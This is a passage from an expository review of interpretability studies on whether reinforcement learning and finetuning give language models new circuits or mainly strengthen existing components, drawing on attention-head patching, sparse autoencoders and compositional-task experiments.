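The hybrid also relies heavily on the trained model, which identifies the tokens where the base model would choose differently and selects the kind of step needed. The experiment shows that, with this help, adding certain directions is enough to bring out much of the ability. It doesn't show how the trained model learned to make these decisions, which could have required a new circuit, just as a model may need a new connection before it can use facts it already knows to pick the right letter in a multiple-choice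 question.

Hybrids closed much less of the gap, only 11%, for four distilled models, which were trained on solutions written by a stronger model. This agrees with Yue and colleagues, who found that a distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that distillation adds or changes mechanisms, but they acknowledge that their method may have failed to find suitable vectors.

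Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* that part of the gain from reinforcement learning can come from the answer format. They trained one sparse autoencoder on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and its reinforcement learning checkpoints so that they could follow each feature through training. The features changed gradually, mostly in late layers. Those that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, breaks between steps and mathematical formatting.

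When the researchers added the strengthened features to the base model, the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. Accuracy changed much less when they scored answers without regard to format. This is close to a thresholded readout, because the base model could already work out many of the answers but was marked wrong for how it presented them. However, another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy without the format requirement from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training also improved the reasoning.

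The autoencoder may have missed some of that improvement because it learned its features from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

### Finetuning and a circuit for tracking objects

Neither of these studies identified a complete circuit before and after training. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) did this for finetuned models in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Their results are less direct evidence about reinforcement learning, but they can show what happens to a known circuit when later training improves an ability.

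The task was to keep track of which object was in each of seven boxes. After a prompt such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q ... Box F contains the", the model should continue with "apple". In the original 7-billion-parameter Llama model, 72 attention heads alone performed the task as well as the full model. Some heads detect the position of the right object, others carry this position to the last token, and a final group uses it to find and copy the object.

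Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three finetuned versions of the model, replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages:

| Model | Finetuning data | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy with the original 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat | Arithmetic, with low-rank finetuning | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat | Arithmetic, with all weights adjusted | 82% | 72% |

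The original circuit reproduced 88–97% of the finetuned models' accuracy, and its heads kept their roles. But the model already had most of that accuracy before finetuning. The original heads account for only six or seven of the 16 points that arithmetic training added. When the researchers searched from scratch for the circuits of the two models finetuned on arithmetic, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original ones. The additional heads performed the same kinds of functions as the original ones.

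To locate the improvement, the researchers copied the outputs of heads from a finetuned model into the original model as both processed the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the final group of heads was enough to raise the original model's accuracy to that of the finetuned model. The original model's later layers could therefore use these outputs without any changes. But the outputs also depend on earlier components, as did the attention patterns copied between Pythia checkpoints, so the improvement may not have originated in these heads.

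Finetuning is best described as strengthening the existing method and adding more attention heads to it. The result counts as a new circuit if we compare which heads are involved, but not if we compare the steps they carry out.

### Attention heads that appear after training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) found more support for the idea that new components appear. They used gradient-based patching to find circuits in models before and after training, prompting the models with the openings of their own solutions. They called an attention head emergent if it belonged to the trained model's circuit but not to the base model's.

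Supervised finetuning on written reasoning produced many such heads, and most stayed in the circuit until the end. GRPO added fewer heads to the circuit, and many soon dropped out as the reward rose and fell.

To find out whether the heads mattered, the researchers set the outputs of about 5 to 10 of them to zero. The models in this test had learned by distillation from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model:

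| Model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 66.2% |
| | Emergent heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 59.0% |
| | Heads found only in the base model's circuit | 30.0% | 23.3% | 53.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 40.0% | 43.3% | 81.9% |
| | Emergent heads | 53.3% | 46.6% | 78.3% |
| | Heads found only in the base model's circuit | 53.3% | 43.3% | 83.1% |

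The evidence is mixed. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so the drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is one problem. The larger model solved four more problems on AIME 2024 without its emergent heads. On AMC, another mathematics competition, the smaller model lost more accuracy without the heads that had supposedly dropped out of its circuit than without the emergent ones, so a head's absence from a circuit found this way is poor evidence that it does nothing.

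Even a large drop would not show that a head was inactive before training. Another of the paper's experiments suggests that some of these heads were already active. The researchers took heads that had entered the circuit after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K and halved their outputs in the base model. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, while its scores on two other tests rose. The AIME drop is only three problems, but halving the outputs of heads that did nothing before reinforcement learning would not have changed any of these scores.

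Park, Jeong and Kang conclude that GRPO mostly improves how a model uses its existing knowledge and pathways. They think finetuning and distillation are more likely to add new ones.

### Learning to combine known functions

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can teach something new comes from tasks where researchers control which skills the model has beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first used finetuning to teach the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 what 25 functions do. Each function changes a string of letters and has a meaningless name, such as "func_16". One function removes repeated letters and another reverses the string, so applying both to "hello" gives "oleh".

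The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train models on problems with one function, two nested functions, or a mixture of both, and tested them on functions left out of this second stage. A model trained only on single functions got about 90% of them right, but solved fewer than 25% of problems with two functions and almost none with three. If the steps were independent and the model could connect them, it would have solved about 81% of the two-function problems and 73% of the three-function problems, so errors on individual steps can't explain the failure.

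When training included two-function problems, accuracy on three functions rose from 5% to about 30%, and on four functions from 1% to 15%. Before this training, most wrong answers ignored the nesting completely. Afterwards, none did, and most errors came from applying a single function incorrectly. Repeated finetuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems did not have this effect, and accuracy on three functions never exceeded 2.6%.

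On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons missed such gains because they used problems that the base models could already solve. The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35% without any reinforcement learning on Countdown, but only if the model had first learned the basic steps of the game.

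These results are consistent with new assembly, but the researchers examined only the models' answers. Llama 3.1 had probably seen many nested functions in computer code during pretraining. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 solutions that each used a single function, which may have taught it to stop after one step. Reinforcement learning could have restored an earlier tendency to work through nested functions rather than created a new one.

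Other experiments suggest that a model must already have some ability to combine skills before reinforcement learning can improve it. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills rarely taught models to combine them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models that had the individual skills to solve chains of three to five problems only if their earlier finetuning had included chains of two. GRPO's weights may explain this, since a model that never completes a chain earns no reward to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved some two-function problems, so it had successes to build on.

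In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) addressed the uncertainty about pretraining by pretraining a transformer themselves on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with far more attempts. Its written steps showed that it had reorganised its simple skills into larger strategies in several phases. Because the pretraining data are known, this is stronger evidence of a new strategy than the Llama experiment. However, a new strategy in the written steps could still come from existing circuits used in a different order.

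Researchers could test this by combining the methods above. They could copy the outputs of individual heads from a model that can combine functions into its predecessor, as Prakash and colleagues did, and see which heads' outputs let the predecessor combine functions too. They could then remove the same heads from the predecessor. If removing them had no effect on any related task, their role in combining functions would probably be new. An effect like the one in *Thinking Sparks!* would suggest that training had adapted something already in use.

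### Larger models and longer training

Work from 2026 weakens the claim that reinforcement learning never extends what a model can solve. Tang and colleagues found that their trillion-parameter model's success over 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. They interpret this as a phase of discovery followed by one in which the model uses its discoveries more reliably.

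An overall score can also hide gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed on all 256 attempts. During training, the model became able to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total it could solve fell. Part of the gain could be luck. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 60% chance of failing all 256. Without any training, it would then have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. A fair comparison would need a second set of attempts from the base model.

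Reinforcement learning also improves the ability to combine skills in larger models and on more realistic problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary mathematics problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy after reinforcement learning on pairs, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

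*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, when models search for information with tools, the trained model's lead over the base model grew with the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite in mathematics. The paper still attributes the gain to strategies that the base model already had. Training led the model to use the more successful strategies more often, and mainly improved how it used the information it found. A model can therefore learn to solve new problems without acquiring a new strategy.

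The newer studies shift the evidence about behaviour more than the evidence about mechanisms. Tang and colleagues describe the early gains in their largest model as unlocking "dormant" abilities, and think that reinforcement learning cannot supply mathematical concepts missing from pretraining. But their evidence comes from the model's solutions, and a newly assembled circuit could produce the same early rise over 1,024 attempts. Studies that examined models' internals before and after reinforcement learning covered models with at most 32 billion parameters, and mostly found that the trained models used existing components more often or at better moments.
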